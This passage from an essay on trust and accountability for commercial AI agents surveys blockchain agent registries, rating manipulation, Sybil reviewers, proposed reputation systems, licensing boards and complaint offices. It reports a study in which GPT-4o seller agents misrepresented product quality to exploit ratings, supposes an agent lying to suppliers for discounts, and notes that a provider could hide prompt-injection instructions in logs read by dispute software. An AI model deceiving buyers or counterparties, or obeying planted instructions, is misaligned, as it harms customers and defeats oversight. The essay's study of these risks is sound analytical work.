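| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
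| Median cost of moving an agent's average past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a file in the standard format that named at least one service. The researchers did not test the services, so the number that worked is probably lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. Most agents on BSC had a valid file, but about 49,000 registrations, almost all on BSC, used the same stock description of a trading agent.

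The number of registrations is a poor guide to the number of agents. Some platforms register names in bulk for their users, and it is legitimate to reserve a name before an agent is ready. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations with little activity behind them. The total has kept growing. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October.

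### How one rating can ruin an average

The reputation registry accepts almost any number, positive or negative, up to a 1 followed by 38 zeros. The designers left the scale open so that people could record stars, response times or dollars of revenue in the same place. This makes the numbers hard to compare. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, some people scored agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, so a 4 could be a very good score or a very bad one. On Base, 730 entries above 100 were revenue figures.

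Without a limit, one reviewer can also set an agent's average to any value. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

v = (n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to t. Xiong and colleagues apply this to the most-rated agent in their data, which had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. To bring its average to zero, a reviewer needs to post one rating of about −155,000. The same formula works in the other direction, so one entry could also give a worthless agent a perfect score.

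Restricting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would stop this trick, but manipulation would still be cheap. Pulling the same agent below 90 would then take 171 ratings of zero, which would cost about 46 cents in total at Base's median fee or $9.40 at Ethereum's. Most agents have far fewer ratings and are easier targets. Among agents rated on a scale of 0 to 100, one extra rating of 100 was enough to lift the median agent to an average of 90 on every chain.

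Using the median instead of the average would force an attacker to post about as many ratings as everyone else combined. For an agent with 1,552 ratings, posting that many would still cost only about $4 on Base.

These costs are tiny even compared with the small sums that agents earn. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of one rating. On eBay, a fake reviewer had to complete a sale first. By contrast, at least 98.7% of the agent ratings on each chain cited neither a payment nor a task, and 94% of reviewers on Base had never made the kind of payment that agents there normally use. ERC-8004 stops an agent's owner and authorized operators from rating it, but the owner can open another account and rate it from that one.

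### Reviewers with the same funder

A new blockchain account needs a little money to pay fees, and anyone can see which account sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first incoming payment, then the first payment to the account that had sent it, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money came from a common source, even when the reviewers were on different chains.

A shared funder suggests that one party controls several accounts, but doesn't prove it. Two strangers who withdraw their first coins from the same exchange might have the same funder, and so might several accounts that a company uses for honest testing. Liu found that one account wrote 65.8% of the feedback on the first 10,000 Ethereum agents, almost all of it labeled "liveness" or "trust". That account was probably an automated service checking whether agents responded. The test also misses cheats who fund each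 account from a different source. Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns and give no error rate, so the true shares of Sybil reviewers could be higher or lower than those in the table.

Still, some groups of accounts behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On BSC, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, nearly three-quarters of the chain's total, for just 312 agents. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract, a small program that runs on the blockchain. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. The main count leaves out accounts funded through contracts, so it may have missed this group.

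The flagged reviewers' motive is clearer on Ethereum than on Base. On Ethereum, they had rated 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a service, compared with 9% of those with no file link. When an agent in the first group also had ratings from other people, the flagged ratings raised its average by a median of 15.9 points, which looks like promotion. On Base, flagged reviewers rated nearly everything, including more than 11,000 agents with no file link and apparently nothing to sell, probably because somebody was running a script down the list of registrations.

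### The designers' position

The ERC-8004 specification warns that Sybil accounts can distort a summary that includes everyone's ratings, and the registry's summary function requires users to choose whose ratings to count. According to CryptoSlate, ERC-8004 is more like a shared record of events, from which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can each calculate their own scores.

This is a fair defense of the registry as a database, but to filter the reviewers, the bakery's owner still has to know which ones are honest, and they are strangers too. The designers expect other services to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet. A company called Helixa calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but customers who use them have to trust Helixa, much as eBay's customers have to trust eBay.

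Xiong and colleagues recommend fixing a scale for each label, limiting how much any one reviewer can affect a score, and requiring each rating to cite a payment or task that the registry can verify. Verification is essential because on Base, where nobody checked the citations, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the 770 ratings that cited a payment, the same share as among ratings that cited nothing.

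Even a verified payment proves little by itself, because a provider can pay its own agent from a second account and get the money back, minus a fee. By contrast, Amazon sellers who bought fake reviews had to give away the product.

Bad records also don't carry over between chains. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, scores on one chain were unrelated to scores on the other. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities across chains so that a penalty on one remains even if the owner later breaks the link. This would help owners who want a shared reputation, but would do little to stop a cheat from abandoning an identity with a bad record and registering a new, unlinked one.

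### Anduin: trust through known providers

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that ignores reviews and rates a provider by tracing payments outward from the buyer's own suppliers. The aim is to find a payment that a fraudster cannot make to itself. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of the payments they studied.

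Suppose the bakery has paid $40 to an invoice-scanning service. A café has paid the same service $30, and has also paid $20 to a bookkeeping agent that the bakery has never used. In the simplest version of Anduin, the agent's score along this route is $20, the smallest of the three payments. The score would rise if more customers had paid both the service and the agent.

A fraudster can invent a thousand cafés and have them pay its own bookkeeping agent a million dollars, because the fraudster keeps the money. But these cafés don't affect the bakery's ratings until they also pay the scanning service, and the fraudster can't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues proved that a fraudster's score can never exceed the amount it has paid to outside providers, no matter how many accounts it creates.

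The ranking method Anduin was tested on 66.1 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from x402, a system that lets software pay for things automatically as it uses the web. The test covered 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time. The best version of Anduin ranked that provider first for about 23% of them. A standard method, which counts how many of a provider's customers share a supplier with the buyer, did equally well but was cheaper to cheat. To reach the top of all 813 buyers' lists, a fraudster would have to spend $358 under the standard method and $8,259, or 20% of everything those buyers had spent, under Anduin.

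Some individual buyers are much cheaper to target. The largest of these had spent $12,612, and a fraudster could reach the top of its list for $291, or 2.3% of that. The fraudster would still profit by stealing more than $291 from this buyer.

The proof also assumes that the fraudster controls none of the providers the buyer already pays, and that no honest customer has paid the fraudster. The fraudster could get around the first assumption by selling the bakery a cheap and perfectly good invoice scanner first. The second is there because Ramji and colleagues treat any payment from an honest customer as a sign of real service, but cheated customers also pay. If a bookkeeping agent fools twenty real cafés, their payments raise its score, and Anduin has no way to record that the cafés regret paying. Anduin therefore defends against invented customers but does little against a provider that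 cheats real ones.

Anduin also can't offer ratings to a buyer that has never paid anyone, or rate a provider with no customers. Few buyers in the data were active enough for the test. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 made another payment in the following 30 days, and 813 of those paid an established provider as their first new one.

### AgentValve: a limit on the money at risk

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to limit how much bad providers can take, on the assumption that some will get through. Each participant sets monetary trust limits for others. A payment goes ahead only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the seller and has enough room for the full amount. The payment takes up that room until the buyer reports on the result. A bad report destroys the room. A good report frees it and also creates a direct limit from buyer to seller, so regular suppliers gradually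 earn room for larger payments.

Suppose two honest participants have each extended a limit of $10 to members of a fraudulent group. The group can then put at most $20 of honest people's money at risk at any moment. Creating more accounts doesn't raise this cap, because every chain from an honest buyer must pass through one of those two limits. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil accounts, the amount at risk never exceeded the cap. Under a simple policy that allowed larger payments to agents with more positive ratings, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fake accounts.

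For the first limits, Zhang and colleagues assume a set of honest founding members, called TrustRoots. Somebody has to choose these members, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that choice. A newcomer can get its first limit by paying a nonrefundable fee of the same amount, so an agent that wants to make $50 of payments pays $50. Friedman and Resnick analyzed this kind of entry fee, and this version has the advantage that the fee matches the harm the newcomer could do at first.

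AgentValve also blocks many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments across it. At best, half went through. For 44 of the 100, no combination of chains had enough capacity. Nearly all payments succeeded in larger, denser simulated networks, so the problem may shrink if the market grows. But buyers know the fewest sellers and most need protection when the market is young.

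Cost is another obstacle, because approving a common type of payment on Ethereum costs between 4 and 21 cents, while the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent. AgentValve would make more sense for larger payments, such as the bakery's $1,840 flour bill, or on a chain with lower fees.

The cap limits the loss at any one moment, but not the total over time. If a buyer doesn't report before a deadline, AgentValve treats the payment as neutral and frees that room under the cap for another payment. The bakery didn't learn that it had paid a fraudster until the real mill asked for its money three weeks later. With a one-week deadline, the fraudster could have reused that room several times by then. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest different deadlines for different services, though a longer deadline also makes honest sellers wait longer for their limits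 to be freed.

### Cairn: a shared memory

Agents could also share what they learn. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built a service for this called Cairn, described in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026). An agent looks up a tool, website or other agent before using it, and afterwards posts a rating with reasons.

Cairn's score runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. Each entry begins with one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one, and real ratings lose half their weight every three days. If n is the total weight of the real ratings and a is the average including the imaginary ones, then

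score = c × a + (1 − c) × 0.5, where c = n/(n + 3).

Cairn reports c, a measure of confidence, alongside the score. A single rating of zero lowers a newcomer only from 0.5 to 0.46, so one malicious reviewer can't do the damage that the −155,000 rating would do under ERC-8004. Ten perfect ratings on the same day raise the score to 0.82, and if no more arrive, it drops to 0.72 after three days. This rapid decay suits software that changes often, but a provider's record of honesty would also disappear within weeks unless customers kept submitting ratings.

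In simulations, Cairn's scores stayed accurate as long as honest reviewers were a majority. As the share of reviewers who gave everyone a zero approached half, the scores suddenly began to mark nearly all the honest agents as bad, so a platform might get little warning. On BSC and Base, flagged reviewers wrote over 90% of the ratings, and if most of those are dishonest, Cairn's method would fail there. Cairn requires reviewers to have an access key, so its safety depends on how hard it is for one person to collect many keys.

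The simulations also showed that customers can be too cautious. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified those that always gave wrong answers almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. (F1 is 1 when a system catches every offender and accuses nobody else.) When agents dealt only with partners above a minimum score and confidence level, F1 fell to 0.07, because they stopped using doubtful partners and so didn't collect the evidence needed to identify the bad ones. To produce useful ratings, a marketplace therefore has to keep trying out untrusted agents, preferably on tasks where mistakes do little harm.

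Chard and colleagues also tried Cairn on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An AI model rated three comments by each of 5,000 agents for qualities such as reasoning and relevance. These ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' "karma", the site's own measure of reputation (r = 0.02). A second AI model's ratings largely agreed with the first's (a correlation of 0.85). The two models could share the same biases, so their agreement doesn't prove that the ratings were right. Still, the results suggest that karma measured popularity rather than quality.

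When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn with a description of a task, the tool or data source that an agent had actually used for it appeared in the top five results 65% of the time, but only 34% of the time if it had mostly bad ratings. The bakery's agent could search for a way to check bank details and never see the reports about a faulty one, so finding no warning doesn't show that a tool is safe.

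### AI agents as buyers

All of these systems assume that buyers use the information well. If the bakery lets an agent choose its suppliers, that agent has to compare them, and early experiments suggest that it might not. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which some AI agents bought on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of restaurants and contractors. The best models came close to the ideal result, but only when the search tool showed them the right businesses, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as better quality.

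Ratings can't reward good work if buyers take the first offer. Sellers would learn to answer quickly instead. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. A marketplace could also reduce the problem by collecting offers for a minute and showing them all at once.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers that could lie. AI sellers privately chose whether to make a high- or low-quality product and what quality to advertise. AI buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying. They then rated the purchase up or down. Both buyers and sellers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

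When the simulation relied on ratings alone, sellers found ways to exploit the system and misrepresented their products. Every rating came from a real purchase, so fake reviews can't explain this. Tying ratings to payments, as Xiong and colleagues recommend for ERC-8004, would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved. Ratings could also appear after a delay, which gave sellers time to cheat before buyers saw the first complaint.

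In another version of the market, sellers could back a claim with a deposit. A buyer who felt cheated could pay a small fee to challenge the claim, and received the deposit if the claim was false. Deposits reduced deception and kept the market working better when the researchers put sellers under financial pressure. An earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers had also found that deposits reduced cheating.

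Deposits deter dishonest sellers only if enough buyers challenge false claims. Suppose a product advertised as high quality sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a poor one costs $3. An honest seller earns $4 and a liar earns $7. If the liar must forfeit an $8 deposit when a buyer challenges the sale, that sale loses $1. If a share q of buyers challenge, the liar earns 7 − 8q on average, which is less than the honest seller's $4 once q is above 37.5%. AI buyers might challenge more often than humans, since they can file a challenge in seconds.

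In the simulation, buyers always discovered the true quality after paying, and the software settled every challenge correctly. Real disputes, such as one over a convincing forged invoice, are harder to settle.

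## Handling complaints and removing bad agents

Outside a simulation, licensing and logging both depend on somebody deciding whether a buyer's challenge is justified and then acting on that decision. If nobody revokes licenses, an agent that passed its exam can keep harming customers for years. Logs and ratings don't help either if nobody acts on them. For example, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to their own agents 11 days before the main attack on Hugging Face began, but let the test continue.

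### From report to sanction

After the provider's latest update removed a safeguard, the bakery's agent paid $1,840 to a fraudster posing as the flour mill. Several people have to do their jobs before the bakery gets its money back and the provider faces any consequence.

| Step | What should happen | Who can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The owner tells the bank, the provider and the office that handles complaints | The owner, who may blame the mill or not know where to complain |
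| Evidence | The provider hands over the log, and the bank identifies who opened the fraudster's account | The provider, by deleting or editing the log; the bank, by answering slowly |
| Finding | An investigator decides whether the update caused the loss | An investigator who is overworked, lacks expertise or sympathizes with the provider |
| Repayment | The provider refunds the $1,840 | A provider that has no money or has disappeared |
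| Sanction | The authority orders the provider to withdraw the faulty version, and fines or suspends it if it knew of the fault | An authority that settles for a warning; banks that never check who is suspended |

Speed matters most at the start, because a bank may be able to freeze a payment within hours. The bakery learned of the fraud three weeks later, when the fraudster had probably emptied the account. Responsibility may also be less clear than it appears from the log. The provider could argue that the owner should have reviewed the month's payments, and an investigator might reasonably split the loss between them.

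A harm leads to a sanction only if every stage of the complaints process succeeds. Suppose 40% of victims complain, investigators get usable evidence for 70% of those complaints, they uphold 60% of the complaints with usable evidence, and the authority sanctions half of the providers it finds at fault. Then only 8.4% of harms lead to a sanction (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5).

A faulty agent rarely has just one victim, though. If the same update misleads 50 bakeries and their complaints succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one leads to a sanction is about 99%. In this respect, a bad agent should be easier to catch than a careless human bookkeeper with one employer. But the complaints aren't independent if they all go to the same office, which is reluctant to punish anyone.

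### How licensing boards treat complaints

Vanderbilt law professor Rebecca Allensworth spent four years studying licensing boards in Tennessee for *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*. Most board members work in the profession they regulate and take a few days off each year to serve.

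One board licenses contractors who install alarm systems. Most of the complaints it received came from consumers, about problems like poor installation and high-pressure selling, and it dismissed most of these consumer complaints. According to Marginal Revolution's review of *The Licensing Racket*, the board was ten times more likely to act on an allegation of unlicensed work than on one about quality or safety. Unlicensed work is easier to prove, since a contractor either has a license or doesn't. That may explain part of the gap, but it doesn't explain why boards gave their stiffest penalties in cases that began with a competitor's complaint.

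*Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024) describes how a complaint moves through a typical board. A member of the profession first judges whether the complaint describes improper practice. Investigators then collect documents and interview witnesses, and a professional or a panel made up mostly of professionals decides whether to bring charges. The board's lawyer usually negotiates a settlement with the accused. If that fails, the case goes to a hearing, where the board makes the final decision on the facts and the penalty. Courts seldom overrule it.

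A state audit in Georgia found that about 2% of complaints against physicians led to public discipline. Many of the rest were probably unfounded, but boards evidently took many others seriously, since they sent private letters eight times as often as they imposed public discipline. The process is also slow. A journalist found that Florida's medical board took an average of 434 days to resolve a case.

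A board can fail even when it has the main facts, as Tennessee's medical board did with a doctor named Michael LaPaglia. In 2014 he pleaded no contest to state charges of dealing drugs, and the board put him on probation and barred him from prescribing controlled substances. While on probation he sold prescriptions for $300 in cash under his partner's name, and forged the signature when the pre-signed forms ran out. He pleaded guilty to two federal felonies, but in July 2019 the board gave him his license back. Nobody told the panel about an earlier disciplinary case in North Carolina, which was in that state's online records. The member who led the discussion was on his second day, after a two-hour orientation, and thought LaPaglia had "a good heart". Allensworth told Freakonomics Radio that the board revoked the license only after a federal court had sentenced LaPaglia to 18 months in prison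 and the case had become widely known.

Allensworth and Gallagher also coded Tennessee's decisions from 2016 to 2020 to see whether such leniency was common. The board found improper prescribing in 79 cases and let the doctor keep practicing in 52 of them. Allensworth and Gallagher blame sympathy for colleagues, vague rules and a shortage of money. License fees pay for most boards, and board members have an interest in keeping those fees low. An office that relied on fees from agent providers could also run short of money.

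In the United Kingdom, a separate tribunal hears cases against doctors. Its panels include laypeople and usually a lawyer. Members are trained and paid, and must follow published guidance on penalties. Allensworth and Gallagher found that 88% of the British cases they compared left the doctor unable to practice, at least for a time, compared with 56% of those in Tennessee. Yet Tennessee gave serious penalties to a larger share of its doctors in 2018, about 1 in 535 compared with 1 in 1,300 in Britain. It also received about four times as many complaints per doctor, and a smaller share of them led to a serious penalty (1.3% compared with 2.3%). So the British tribunal is harsher once a case reaches it, but this doesn't prove that British patients are safer. Allensworth cautions that the two health systems are too different to say confidently that the procedure explains the outcomes.

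Reviewers have mostly praised the book. Archbridge Institute's *Book Review The Licensing Racket* notes that the book relies more on meetings and interviews than earlier books did, and draws mostly on one state. Its worst cases may therefore be unrepresentative, although the coded decisions suggest that leniency was common in Tennessee. A Cato Institute review says it is tempting to dismiss Allensworth's call for larger budgets, since taxpayers would provide the money. She answers that lax discipline costs more, because it worsened an opioid crisis that Tennessee alone has spent billions of dollars fighting.

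### Six million complaints a year

A complaint office can also help people without deciding who is right. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus to the company concerned, which has 15 days to respond, or 60 if it needs longer. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints in 2025, nearly 19 times as many as in 2019. Companies answered 99.6% of the forwarded complaints on time, though they missed the deadline for 31% of those about student loans.

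Companies often answer complaints promptly without providing a remedy. They closed 53% of the complaints with only an explanation and 37% with a correction or other non-monetary help. Fewer than 1% led to a payment, partly because 88% of all complaints concerned credit reports, where people usually want an error removed. Complaints about checking and savings accounts are closer to the bakery's. Companies paid something in 10% of those, for a total of about $60 million, or an average of $573 per complaint received. The companies reported these amounts, and the bureau hasn't verified them.

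The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirms that the person complaining has a relationship with the company, but not that the allegation is accurate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB private education loan ombudsman receives record number of complaints* (2026). Its complaint system works as well as it does because the companies are identifiable, are supervised and want to stay in business, whereas the anonymous provider of a bookkeeping agent could ignore a complaint.

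For over a decade, people could also choose to have their accounts published. Joel Jacobs, a reporter at ProPublica, writes in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move* (2026) that he used these accounts to find patterns of misconduct, as did regulators and investigators. Yiwei Dou and Yongoh Roh found in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection* that after the bureau began publishing data on mortgage complaints, mortgage applications fell more at banks with more complaints in the area. The bureau released that data before it published any written accounts, so the study can't show how much the accounts added to the effect.

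On August 14, 2026, the bureau announced that it would stop publishing these accounts and the accompanying charts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026). The CFPB argued that they were unverified, one-sided and of little use to the public. The National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* objected that the public needs them to hold companies accountable. The bureau is right that raw complaints can mislead, partly because companies with more customers usually get more complaints. But it could have fixed that by publishing complaints per thousand customers and their outcomes, which would also be a sensible format for AI agents.

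Complaint offices also depend on the government in power. According to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026), the acting director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) once ordered staff to stop work while the administration tried to fire nearly all of them, and 16,000 complaints reportedly piled up.

### Getting the money back first

Card networks provide a faster remedy, called a chargeback. A customer who disputes a charge asks the bank that issued the card to reverse it. That bank recovers the money from the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller, and the seller must then produce evidence to get it back. US law gives consumers 60 days after receiving a credit card bill to dispute an error on it.

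Chargebacks can also lead to a sanction without a hearing. Visa announced that from April 2026, it would treat a US merchant's disputes as excessive once fraud reports and disputes reached 1.5% of its online sales and totalled at least 1,500 in a month. The merchant's bank then faces fees and may drop the merchant. An agent provider with 100,000 card sales a month would reach the limit at 1,500 disputes. A provider with 1,000 sales could cheat every customer and stay below the 1,500 minimum, so its bank would have to notice the cheating another way.

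The speed of chargebacks can hurt honest sellers. Some customers receive what they ordered and dispute the charge anyway, and the seller often owes a fee even if it wins the dispute. Chargebacks also cover only card payments. The bakery's agent sent the money by bank transfer, which is much harder to reverse. Even if the agent had used a card, the bank might have replied that the owner had authorized it to pay.

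Online marketplaces settle disputes on a similar scale. Colin Rule, who ran eBay's dispute system until 2011, said it handled about 60 million disputes a year and that the software resolved 90% of them without an employee. The buyer and seller tell the software what happened, and it suggests standard solutions, such as a refund once the goods are returned. Staff step in only if the two sides can't agree. eBay could enforce the result because it controlled the seller's account.

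The European Union built a public platform for online disputes that passed complaints to traders but could not make them respond, and traders usually ignored the complaints. The European Commission estimated that only about 200 cases a year reached an independent dispute body, and the EU closed the platform in July 2025. A dispute system for AI agents would probably need control over something the provider wants, such as a deposit, a payment account or access to customers.

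eBay's method would suit small disputes about agents, since the log provides much of the evidence. But the software that evaluates the evidence would need protection against prompt injection, because a dishonest provider could hide instructions to that software in its own log.

### Harms that nobody reports

All of these systems depend on complaints. Allensworth points out that this is an odd way to supervise licensed professionals, because the usual argument for licensing them is that customers can't judge their work. A patient may not know that a treatment was wrong, and the bakery may never learn that its agent sent an employee's sick note to a supplier. The employee, who was harmed most, never hired the agent and has no reason to suspect it.

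Other customers like the misconduct because they benefit from it. LaPaglia's customers, for example, got the prescriptions they paid for. An agent that lies to suppliers to get the bakery a discount could likewise please the owner and get perfect ratings. Complaints would then have to come from the suppliers, who might not know they were dealing with an agent.

Even people who know they were wronged may not complain. Some don't know that a board exists, and others fear retaliation, embarrassment or a long investigation. Colleagues rarely report one another, out of loyalty. A company that loses money because of an AI agent might keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers.

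An authority can use sources other than complaints, but licensing boards often ignore them. Allensworth and Gallagher cite a finding that a physician with ten malpractice payouts had only a one-in-three chance of board discipline. Banks could report every agent payment they had to reverse, and insurers could report claims. A regulator could also inspect a random sample of logs, which would catch some harms that no victim had noticed.

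### Complaints written by AI

Some offices already receive more complaints than they can examine. The CFPB blames large language models and AI agents for helping "bad actors" flood it with repeated and baseless complaints. It doesn't estimate how many complaints AI wrote, and other causes may matter as much. The bureau also blamed social media influencers and credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad marks removed from their credit reports (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*).

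In 2025, companies returned about 470,000 complaints to the bureau because they suspected the complaints were fraudulent, and one national credit reporting company accounted for over 90% of those. It may receive more false complaints than its competitors, or it may be quicker to call complaints fraudulent. The figures can't show which, because each company decides for itself whether to call a complaint it receives fraudulent.

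As with online reviews, the use of AI to write a complaint is a poor test of whether the complaint is honest. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) describes software that credit bureaus use to reject batches of complaints with common phrases, at a time when consumers are drafting complaints with ChatGPT. Two people with the same genuine problem who ask the same chatbot for help may send nearly identical letters, and the software could reject both.

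False complaints do harm even if nobody believes them. Suppose an office receives 1,000 genuine complaints a month and can investigate 2,000. If a dishonest provider adds 9,000 convincing fakes and the staff choose at random, they will investigate only about 200 of the genuine ones. The fakes don't have to name anyone in particular to protect the provider from investigation.

The CFPB has responded by telling people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before filing a complaint with the agency, and by planning stronger identity checks. In a statement from Americans for Financial Reform, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center called the new first step an apparent attempt to stifle complaints and said the law doesn't require it. Asking the company first screens out problems it would readily fix, but it also takes time, and some people with a genuine grievance will give up.

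For AI agents, the office could require each complaint to cite a payment or log entry that it can check automatically. A small deposit, refunded unless the complaint proves dishonest, would also help. At $5 each, anyone filing the 9,000 fakes would risk $45,000, while a genuine victim would get the $5 back. Some victims of very small losses still wouldn't bother to file, and people harmed by an agent they never hired might have no transaction to cite, so they would need another way to complain.

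Competitors can also file false complaints to get an agent suspended. If 100 complaints triggered automatic suspension, a rival would need only 100 accounts to remove the agent from the market. It is safer to let a sudden rise in complaints trigger an inspection, and to suspend the agent only once someone has confirmed the reported fault in at least one log.

### What punishment means for software

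An AI agent has no career to lose, so a sanction has to stop it from acting, repair the damage, or penalize its provider. An agent's credentials are the digital keys that prove to a bank or website which agent is making a request. If the authority suspends them, every service that checks them will reject the agent's requests.

| Sanction | What it achieves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one copy's credentials | Stops that copy wherever services check credentials | Identical copies carry on |
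| Withdraw a version | Stops a shared fault in every copy | The provider renames the software |
| Bar the provider | Protects its future customers | The owners return through another company |
| Forfeit a stake | Costs the provider money without a lawsuit | The stake is smaller than the gain |
| Compensate the victim | Repairs a financial loss | The provider has no money, or money can't undo the harm |

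Barring one copy is the weakest of these options. If a provider runs 500 copies of a bookkeeping agent and the authority suspends the one that paid a forged invoice, the other 499 keep paying bills with the same fault. The provider can start a replacement within minutes, under a new identity that costs a few cents on some registries. Being barred doesn't correct the copy's behavior, and the provider loses too little to have a reason to fix the fault.

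The authority can reach all 500 copies only if it knows that they belong together, and it can keep out their replacements only if it knows who is behind them. Card networks have had this problem with dishonest merchants, whose owners can reopen under another company name. Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that banks have dropped for reasons such as fraud or excessive chargebacks. Each entry includes the names of the main owners and stays on the list for five years. Banks check the list before they accept a new merchant.

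Medicine has such a list, but few people use it. The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026), an excerpt from Allensworth's book, describes a neurosurgeon who lost his license in one state after a patient's death. He still had a license in Montana, and a veterans' hospital in Iowa hired him, against its own rules. A national data bank records discipline against doctors, but patients can't see it, and only three boards paid the extra $2 per license holder for automatic alerts. Some disciplined doctors end up treating patients who have little choice of doctor. In Georgia's public prisons, one in five doctors had a serious disciplinary record, eight times the rate for the state as a whole. A barred agent might also move to small websites that don't check credentials and whose customers can't afford anything better.

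Partial sanctions could work better on software than on people. LaPaglia evaded the limit on his prescribing by using his partner's name and registration number. If an authority barred the bakery's agent from paying new accounts, the bank could enforce the rule on every payment, but the sanction would still fail if the provider could use another agent's credentials.

A partial sanction is also useful while a complaint is still being investigated. British tribunals can suspend a doctor during an investigation, but suspending a bookkeeping agent with 10,000 customers would leave all of them without a bookkeeper at once. Blocking only payments to new accounts would stop payments on the forged invoices and still let the agent pay the usual suppliers. The provider should then get a prompt hearing, because a mistaken restriction could drive its customers away.

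Barring a provider doesn't pay back its victims. If 50 bakeries each lost $1,840, repaying them would take $92,000, and a $5,000 stake would cover about 5% of that. The rest would have to come from the provider, if anyone can identify it, or from its insurer. If the provider couldn't afford both a fine and repayment, collecting the fine first could leave less for the victims, so the rules should put victims ahead of the treasury.

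## Which tool suits which kind of agent

A provider that can't afford to repay its victims also has less reason to avoid harming them, which strengthens the case for checking it in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists this as one of four considerations for choosing between safety rules, which apply before harm occurs, and lawsuits, which come afterward. The paper is about accidents in general, but the same considerations help decide which AI agents need a license, because ratings, complaints and forfeited stakes, like lawsuits, penalize a provider only after it has done harm.

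### Rules beforehand or consequences afterward

The choice depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A bookkeeping provider knows which of its customers have messy accounts, so it may choose better precautions than an authority would. Sometimes the authority knows more, for instance about a prompt injection attack that has already hit fifty other firms. A rule can then make providers guard against a danger they would have underestimated.

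Shavell also asks whether wrongdoers can pay for the harm they do and whether anyone will sue them. Victims may not sue if the harm is hard to trace or is spread thinly over many people. Last, he considers what each system costs to run. An authority has to test every entrant, while a court or complaint office deals only with the cases that reach it.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell's companion paper, turns most of this into mathematics, which an example with invented figures can illustrate. Suppose spending x dollars per customer on precautions reduces the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + x), and an accident does h dollars of harm. The total cost to society is

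x + h/(1 + x),

which is lowest when x = √h − 1. If an agent that pays bills can do $10,000 of harm, its provider should spend $99, leaving a 1% chance of an accident. But a provider that expects to answer for only a quarter of its accidents will act as if the harm were $2,500. It will spend $49, and the chance of an accident doubles to 2%. A provider that answers for every accident but owns only $2,500 will do the same.

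A rule could require more care, but Shavell assumes that the authority can't tell risky providers from safe ones and has to set a single standard. Suppose half the providers run agents that pay bills, and the other half run agents that only type bills into a ledger and can do $400 of harm. The ledger agents need $19 of care. The best single standard is $71, which is too much for them and too little for the agents that pay bills.

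Combining a rule with lawsuits works better if providers are held liable for most of their accidents. If they are held liable for 81%, the threat of lawsuits alone leads the riskier providers to spend $89. The authority can then lower its standard to $19, which suits the ledger agents. If providers are held liable for only a quarter of accidents, the threat is too weak to help, and the best standard is still $71.

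Shavell proved that this pattern holds generally. Using both a rule and the threat of lawsuits is best, with two exceptions. If the threat is very weak, a rule alone does as well, and if it is perfect, no rule is necessary. For AI agents, this suggests that a license exam can be less demanding where logs and complaints reliably catch bad providers.

### The cost per entrant

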